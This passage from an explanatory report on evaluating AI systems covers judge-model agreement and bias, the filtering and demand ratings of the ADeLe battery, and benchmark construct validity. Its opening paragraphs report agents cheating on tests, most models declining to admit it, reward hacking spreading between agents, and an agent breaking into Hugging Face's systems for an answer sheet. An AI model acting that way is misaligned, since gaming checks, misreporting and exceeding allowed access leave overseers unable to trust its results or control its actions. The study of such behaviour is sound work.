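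The UK's AI Security Institute uses a narrower definition, under which an agent cheats if it does something prohibited or outside the scope of the task to succeed. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the institute tested cheated at least some of the time, and that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of tests. Asking the models doesn't help much, because most of the five wouldn't admit to cheating, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026) describes the most extreme case so far, in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems to get a benchmark's answer sheet.

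The scoring rule may encourage cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of the agents that then saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated as well.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known shortcuts into its tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent cheats by using one, without a human or a judge model reading the transcript. An agent that finds a shortcut nobody planted can still escape detection, so the measured rate of cheating is a minimum.

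### How far judge models agree with experts

Judge models do best on simple decisions. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), a judge model read 100 pieces of reasoning and decided whether each mainly tried to solve a problem or concluded that the problem was unsolvable. Its agreement with each of two human markers was 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The two people agreed with each other at 0.96, so replacing one of them with the model would have barely changed the level of agreement.

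Legal reasoning is much harder to grade. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) asked judge models whether selected passages were enough to explain a court's decision. At best, their agreement with a legal expert was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. The models also gave inconsistent verdicts on the same document, while the expert's were stable. The figures are very uncertain because they come from only 30 documents, but nothing suggests agreement close to 0.94.

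Judge models have particular trouble with questions they can't answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using questions with known answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, and the researchers looked at the cases where exactly one of the two answers was right. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 in factual knowledge and 0.90 in programming.

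The strongest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was usually right to prefer its own answers. In mathematics, about 97 per cent of these preferences were correct. But when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own 86 per cent of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. Suppose its answer is right in 95 of 100 disputed cases. If it chooses its own answer in all 95 and in 4 of the other 5, about 96 per cent of its preferences for itself are still correct.

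The bias therefore does little harm when a strong model judges weaker ones, but it could do a lot of harm when a model judges others better than itself. Chen and colleagues found that the bias shrank when judges reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Many current models do this by default, so they may be less biased than the models in the study.

Giving the judge a correct answer also helps. According to the summary of *No Free Labels* in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves, but agreed much better with human markers when given a good reference answer written by a person. The judge then only has to compare two answers, but somebody has to write the reference.

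Judges also have biases unrelated to difficulty. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) cites studies in which judges favoured longer answers, or answers in a particular position. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes a typical prompt that tells the judge to ignore the answers' length and order. Chen and colleagues dealt with the effect of order more dependably by asking twice, with the answers swapped, and recording a tie if the judge changed its preference.

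A tester who knows how often a judge is wrong can allow for it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds two error rates into the estimate of a model's score. In simple form:

share accepted = share correct × t + (1 − share correct) × f

Here t is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If t is 95 per cent and f is 20 per cent, a model that gets 60 per cent right will appear to get 65 per cent. The tester can work backwards from 65 to 60, as when correcting for guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test, where t is 100 per cent and f is 25 per cent.

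The calculation goes wrong if f differs between the models under test. Suppose a second model also gets 60 per cent right but writes so convincingly that the judge accepts 40 per cent of its wrong answers. Its measured score will be 73 per cent, and a tester who corrects this using the first model's error rates will get about 71 instead of 60. The error rates can also change over time. Bavaresco (2025) points out that a company may retrain or withdraw a judge model, which can make later scores impossible to compare with earlier ones.

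### How ADeLe graded its items

These limits affected which items went into ADeLe, the large battery of items rated on 18 demands. Zhou and colleagues wanted AI models to mark all the answers, so they left out tasks that call for long passages or have several valid answers, and required every question to have an objective answer. They then took up to 500 items from each remaining task and filtered them in three steps.

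| Step | Items left | What became more reliable | What the test lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose tasks with one checkable answer | 21,996 | Marking against a key | Essays, long explanations, open-ended design |
| Remove items that GPT-4o considered clearly mislabelled, subjective or ambiguous | 18,462 | The answer key and the wording | Some sound items, and unclear requests of the kind real users make |
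| Remove items without a usable set of demand ratings | 18,291 | The demand profiles | Among others, items that OpenAI's content filter blocked |
| Remove items on which two judge models didn't clearly agree | 16,108 | The marks | Items whose answers are hard to judge |

The filter for mislabelled items is the most questionable. A researcher checked 50 items whose answer keys GPT-4o had rated as surely wrong, and agreed in 32 per cent, disagreed in 6 per cent and couldn't tell in 62 per cent. GPT-4o may rate a correct key as wrong when it can't solve the problem, so this step may have removed some of the hardest valid items. The ambiguity ratings were easier to check, and the researcher agreed with 70 per cent of them and disagreed with 22 per cent.

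In the last step, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each received the question, its answer key and GPT-4o's answer, and rated that answer from 1 (surely incorrect) to 5 (surely correct). An item stayed only if both judges gave at least 4 or both gave at most 2. Using a second company's model was a sensible precaution, since GPT-4o was marking its own answers.

Zhou and colleagues then checked 100 randomly chosen gradings and found that 98 per cent were correct. That is a very good result, although with a sample of 100 the true figure could be as low as about 93 per cent. The check also covered only the items that were kept. The judges would probably have done worse on the 12 per cent that the last step removed for being hard to mark.

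The first choice probably narrowed the test more than any later filter. A battery without long answers can contain few items that demand a lot of writing skill, which helps explain why ADeLe has only one usable item at the highest level of verbal expression.

### What human marking costs

People can mark essays, but marking by hand on ADeLe's scale would take a lot of work. Fifteen models each answered 16,108 items, which gives 241,620 answers. At one minute each, marking them would take about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work for one person. Having a second person check every answer would double that.

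People are also inconsistent. The software developers in METR's study rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had adopted, although they had to work without some of their usual tools. ADeLe's human raters were sometimes inconsistent, perhaps because they were tired. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that a judge model trained on human marks learns such faults too.

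Fluent writing can mislead people as well as machines. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which includes writing a legal judgment. The models' average accuracy on the substance was below 40 per cent. Yet the examiners observed that the best models' texts looked like real judgments and could seem professionally drafted to a non-expert. Cheaper, non-expert graders might therefore have passed these models. A judge model could not replace the examiners either, because its grades differed substantially from theirs.

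Testers can have experts mark a small sample of answers and use those marks to correct a judge model's verdicts on the rest. This works best when the judge is clearly better than the model under test. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than that model, this method can at most halve the number of expert marks needed. The reductions in the paper's experiments were smaller still. The limit puts a number on Hernández-Orallo's cognitive-judge problem, and it matters most for the newest models, because there may be no better model to judge them.

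## Whether an automated score measures what its name says

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is named after. Software might mark every answer to a mathematics test correctly, but if the questions are hard mainly because they are long, the score partly measures how well a system handles long texts. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, cite the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that the question of construct validity arises whenever a test is supposed to measure a quality that nobody can measure directly.

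### Four kinds of evidence

Testers can look for several kinds of evidence that a score is valid:

- Content validity: the items cover all the important parts of the ability.
- Convergent validity: the score agrees with other tests of the same ability.
- Discriminant validity: the score agrees less with tests of different abilities.
- Predictive validity: the score predicts how well the test-taker will do later, ideally outside the test.

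Kearns applies the second and third to mathematics. If MATH, FrontierMath and AIME all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should agree with each other to some degree and agree less with scores on tests of something else.

Scores on two tests can also agree because the tests share a format. Suppose many systems take a mathematics test and a history test, each in a multiple-choice and a written version. If the two mathematics tests correlate at 0.5 and the two multiple-choice tests at 0.8, the scores depend more on the format than on the subject. A tester who had only the multiple-choice versions might conclude from the 0.8 that mathematics and history are nearly the same ability.

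This evidence can help only after someone has defined the ability. Branford and Kraft give the example of a software engineer who wants to know whether a model's mathematics is accurate enough for a product, and a cognitive scientist who wants to compare it with human thinking. Both would call what they want to measure "mathematical ability", but they need different tests.

### Leaving something out, or letting something in

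A test can leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, which psychologists call construct under-representation. It can also let something else affect the score, which they call construct-irrelevant variance. The two versions of RIMO, a benchmark of olympiad mathematics, illustrate how automation can cause both.

RIMO-N's designers rewrote each problem to have a single number as its answer. Software can check a number immediately, but a correct number doesn't show that the system could prove its result. RIMO-P requires a proof in steps, and a judge model stops marking at the first faulty step. Models scored lower on RIMO-P, which the designers attributed to weaker mathematical reasoning. However, when Zhou and colleagues rated both versions on ADeLe's scales, RIMO-P's reasoning demands were only moderately higher. Its demands for comprehension and especially written expression increased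 more, and the marking method was also different. Any of these differences could explain the lower scores.

GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, has a similar problem as a measure of reasoning. A distilled model with 14 billion parameters scored 59.1 per cent on GPQA and 61.8 per cent on the easier part of OlymMATH, although GPQA demands less reasoning. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower score to how much scientific knowledge GPQA requires.

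### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often benchmark designers deal with such problems. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a small language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

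| Aspect of the benchmark | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Definition of the ability | 78% gave one, but 48% of these definitions were contested |
| Realism | Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks |
| Choice of items | At least 27% relied partly on whatever items were easy to obtain |
| Source of items | 31% included items written by language models |
| Scoring | 81% used exact match for at least some items, and 41% used nothing else |
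| Comparison of models | 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty |
| Evidence of validity | 53% offered some |

Together, the first two figures mean that only about 41 per cent of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition of what they measured. Almost every paper had at least one weakness.

Using easily available questions can distort a test in ways that are hard to notice. AIME, a school mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on AIME questions therefore won't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

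The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read a sample of 46 papers independently, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many benchmarks that companies published themselves.

A benchmark can be valid even if its designers never argued for its validity, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they conclude from the review that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, which they judge generally valid for the grade-school mathematics it contains. The score becomes misleading when people treat it as a measure of logical reasoning in general, since the problems also require reading and arithmetic. Models also do much worse on newly written questions of the same kind, so some of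 their success on the originals probably comes from memory.

### ADeLe's verdict on 14 benchmarks

ADeLe allows a more direct check, because its ratings describe what the items require instead of what the designers wrote about them. Zhou and colleagues set two criteria, using demand levels from 0 to 5:

- Sensitivity: on a demand that the designers claim to measure, the items' levels should average at least 2, with a standard deviation of at least 1.
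- Specificity: on every other demand, the average should be below 2.

A benchmark with half its items at level 1 and half at level 3 would just meet the sensitivity criterion, but one with all its items at level 4 would fail because the levels would not vary.

The ADeLe Team gives each benchmark a validity percentage. The figures match the number of demands that are both claimed and measured, divided by the number that are claimed, measured or both. A demand counts as measured if it meets the sensitivity criterion.

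| Benchmark | Claimed and measured | Claimed, not measured | Measured, not claimed | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciBench | Applied sciences, natural sciences | Formal sciences, social sciences, metacognition | – | 40% |
| Omni-Math | Conceptualisation, logical reasoning | Formal sciences, quantitative reasoning | Attention, identifying relevant information | 33% |
| ChemLLMBench | Verbal comprehension, formal sciences | Verbal expression, natural sciences | Attention, identifying relevant information, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning | 25% |
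| MMLU-Pro | Applied sciences | Everyday knowledge, formal, natural and social sciences, quantitative and logical reasoning | – | 17% |
| LiveBench Math | Logical reasoning | Conceptualisation, formal sciences, quantitative reasoning | Atypicality, calibrating knowns and unknowns | 17% |
| Civil Service Exam | – | Logical reasoning | Applied sciences, social sciences | 0% |
| Data Analysis | – | Conceptualisation, formal sciences, quantitative reasoning | Everyday knowledge | 0% |
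| LSAT | – | Verbal comprehension, conceptualisation, metacognition, logical reasoning | Everyday knowledge, social sciences | 0% |
| MedCalcBench | – | Formal sciences, natural sciences, quantitative reasoning | Attention | 0% |
| MenatQA | – | Quantitative and logical reasoning | Everyday knowledge | 0% |
| LiveBench Reasoning | – | Logical reasoning, spatial reasoning | Conceptualisation, identifying relevant information | 0% |
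| SAT | – | Metacognition | Atypicality | 0% |
| TempReason | – | Quantitative and logical reasoning | Everyday knowledge | 0% |
| TimeQA | – | Quantitative and logical reasoning | Everyday knowledge | 0% |

The other six benchmarks in ADeLe didn't meet the sensitivity criterion on any demand, so they don't appear. They would also score zero by the same rule, which leaves 5 of the 20 benchmarks with any overlap between what the designers claimed to measure and what the items measure.

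MedCalcBench's designers say it tests knowledge of medical calculations, extraction of a patient's attributes, and arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues translated these claims into formal sciences, natural sciences and quantitative reasoning, but none of the three met the criterion. Attention met it, with an average level of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.2. They conclude that the benchmark really measures whether a model can find the information it needs in the text.

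However, ADeLe's attention scale is about finding particular details in the material, which fairly describes extracting a patient's attributes. If attention counted as a demand that MedCalcBench claims to measure, one of four demands would match and the benchmark would score 25 per cent instead of zero. Its average for attention is also right at the cut-off, and if it were slightly lower, the benchmark would count as measuring nothing.

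### How much depends on the criteria

Several other verdicts would change just as easily. Omni-Math's standard deviation for logical reasoning is 1.0, again right at the cut-off. A slightly lower value would reduce the benchmark's validity from 33 to 17 per cent. Validity also depends on how the dimensions are listed. SciBench's designers claim to measure metacognition, which the table counts as one demand, but ADeLe has three metacognitive scales. Counting all three would lower SciBench from 40 to 29 per cent with no change to its questions.

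The requirement of a wide spread is the most debatable part. ChemLLMBench is a chemistry benchmark, yet it doesn't count as measuring knowledge of the natural sciences. The likely reason is that nearly all its questions need a lot of chemistry, since Zhou and colleagues say that specialised benchmarks like this one make high demands in their own fields.

The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad would also fail the criterion. Its six problems are nearly all at level 4 or 5 in logical reasoning, so their standard deviation can't be much above 0.5. Yet Zhou and colleagues accept that models do badly on it because it demands so much reasoning. A wide spread of levels is necessary for drawing a characteristic curve, but not for finding out whether a system has reached one particular level.

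The percentages are also too lenient in one way, because they count an unclaimed demand only if its levels are spread out. A mathematics benchmark whose items all required level 3 reading would violate the specificity criterion but would not be marked down for it in the table.

GPT-4o's ratings may also be biased upward. In the sample of 900 ratings that people checked, Zhou and colleagues found some that were two or more levels above the human consensus but none that were two or more levels below it. Errors in one direction don't cancel out in a benchmark's average as random errors largely would, so they could push demands over the cut-off and make benchmarks seem to measure more things than they do.

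Changing the rater might also change some verdicts. DeepSeek-V3's ratings agreed with people's less for the formal sciences (0.67) than for any other demand, and the designers of 7 of the 14 benchmarks claim to measure knowledge of the formal sciences. Recalculating the table with DeepSeek-V3's ratings would show how many verdicts change.

The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. There is better support for the general finding that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what its items require. That finding doesn't depend on any one cut-off, and the experts in Bean and colleagues' study found related faults by reading the papers.

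### What can replace school and work

Psychologists could check intelligence tests against success at school and work, which people already cared about and which didn't come from the tests. A test of machines that avoids a human reference needs something else to be checked against.

The closest equivalent is how well a system does its job once people use it. Only 31 per cent of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with a comparison to a more realistic setting. Some such checks rely on human judgement again, as when software maintainers decided whether to accept a model's code. Others don't, because whether a bridge stands or a patient recovers doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the design or diagnosis. But success at a job usually takes many abilities, so it can't easily show that a score labelled "logical reasoning" measures logical reasoning.

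Zhou and colleagues rely mainly on how well the ratings predict success on new items. In the preprint, they say that the demand levels have no ground truth and that humans are not the gold standard, so a rubric also needs to predict well. Predictive power can at least show that some lists of demands are better than others. On familiar tasks, ADeLe's ratings had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.66 for both Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals, and a list of six kinds of task, such as summarising and technical assistance. Those two lists contain fewer ratings, but even six of ADeLe's dimensions did much better.

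Prediction can't confirm the names, though. If somebody swapped the labels "attention" and "logical reasoning" throughout ADeLe, every prediction would stay the same, because the random forest uses only the numbers. The names depend on the rubrics and on people agreeing that the ratings fit them, so human understanding is still part of the evidence.

An experiment could test the names more directly. Zhou and colleagues argue that if the 14-billion-parameter model's quantitative ability fell from 4.5 to 3, its GSM8K score would hardly change, but that a fall to 1 would greatly lower it. Researchers could check this by impairing only a model's arithmetic. Giving a model a calculator would be easier. If the quantitative scale does measure quantitative ability, success should then rise mostly on items with high quantitative demands. If the scale's label had been swapped with another's, the results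 would contradict the label.

Agreement between independent measures is another possible sign that a score measures what its name says, but a weak one, because AI systems have improved at almost everything together. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon agree closely even though they use different tasks and units, but a model's release date would also correlate with both. To show that two tests measure the same particular ability, testers also need evidence that the tests agree less with tests of other abilities than with each other. That evidence is scarce, because benchmarks from different subjects correlate almost as strongly as benchmarks from the same subject.

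A theory can also predict results before anyone takes the test. If complexity makes items hard, success should fall as complexity rises, and random behaviour should score zero. But correct predictions don't show that the items require general intelligence. Scores on the C-test also correlated with people's IQ scores, yet a simple program beat the human average on that test.

These checks have different weaknesses, so a measure that passed several would be much better supported than one that passed only the easiest. Outcomes that don't depend on human opinion matter more for abilities beyond any human's, because people can no longer judge directly whether the items require what the rubric says.

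### When models write, rate and mark the test

One objection is that automated testing is circular, because AI models now do so much of it that they may only confirm one another's mistakes. In ADeLe, GPT-4o filtered the items, rated their demands, helped to mark the answers and was also one of the 15 models tested. In other work, models also write the questions.

Models can agree because they make the same errors. Suppose two models each give the wrong verdict on 10 per cent of answers. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 81 per cent of answers and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they will agree on 82 per cent. If they make the same errors, they will agree on every answer but be no more accurate. High agreement between models is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless there is some reason to think their errors differ.

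ADeLe's results allow a partial check. Of the 15 models, GPT-4o had the most predictable successes, whether the items were rated by GPT-4o itself, DeepSeek-V3 or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Rating its own test is therefore not the main explanation. A likelier one is the last filter, which kept an item only if two judge models clearly agreed about GPT-4o's answer to it. This probably made the marks for GPT-4o more reliable than those for the other models.

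Zhou and colleagues also examined whether GPT-4o tended to misjudge the demands of questions it got wrong. The correlation averaged −0.06 over the 18 demands, so there is no sign of a general effect. For individual demands it ranged from −0.35 for attention to 0.38 for applied sciences. With only about 50 items per demand, many of these values could be due to chance, but one or two could reflect a real effect.

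Using models from different companies helps only as far as their errors differ. A more reliable way to avoid circularity is to add a check that doesn't rely on a language model's opinion, such as running a program, checking a formal proof, waiting for an outcome or asking an expert.

### When automation pays

For marking, the trade-off is easy to calculate. The error in an average score has two sources:

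expected squared error = bias² + variance ÷ number of answers

Bias is the average error that would remain even with unlimited answers. The other source of error is chance, which shrinks as the number of answers grows. Suppose a system's true score is 60 per cent. Experts who mark 100 answers without bias will typically be off by about 4.9 percentage points because the sample is small. Software that marks 10,000 answers will typically be off by only about 0.5 points through chance, so it will give the better estimate if its bias is below about 4.9 points. If the experts marked 1,000 answers, the software's bias would have to be below about 1.5 points.

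When we compare systems, a marker's bias matters only if it differs between them, since taking 5 points off every system leaves their order unchanged. Consistency is also an advantage of automation. Bean and colleagues' experts often disagreed about the same paper, so part of any difference between two papers may come from who read them.

More items of the same kind can't make up for missing content. Suppose a test called "writing" should cover grammar and essays equally. A system that gets 90 per cent for grammar and 50 per cent for essays should then score 70. If the test includes only grammar because software can't mark essays, the system will score about 90, whether the test has a hundred items or a million. Renaming the test "grammar" would remove the error without changing any items. Bean and colleagues similarly advise designers to state which parts of an ability their benchmark excludes.

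Human checks of a sample can fix some of these problems. Testers can use them to estimate how often a judge model is wrong, correct the average score and find common faults. They can also use them to see whether the test took place under the right conditions. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on mathematics problems, let anyone try the problems in its first round, and nobody could confirm that the systems had worked without human help. In the next round, according to Nature, the team ran the models itself and had 30 mathematicians vet the answers.

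Checking a sample of marks is likely to miss rare faults. If 1 mark in 1,000 is badly wrong, a check of 100 marks has about a 90 per cent chance of finding none. Checks also fail where the checker can't judge the item, as happened with most of the answer keys that GPT-4o had flagged as wrong in ADeLe. And a sample of marked answers can't show which tasks the test left out. To find those, a person has to judge the items against a definition of the ability, but only once for each version of the test.
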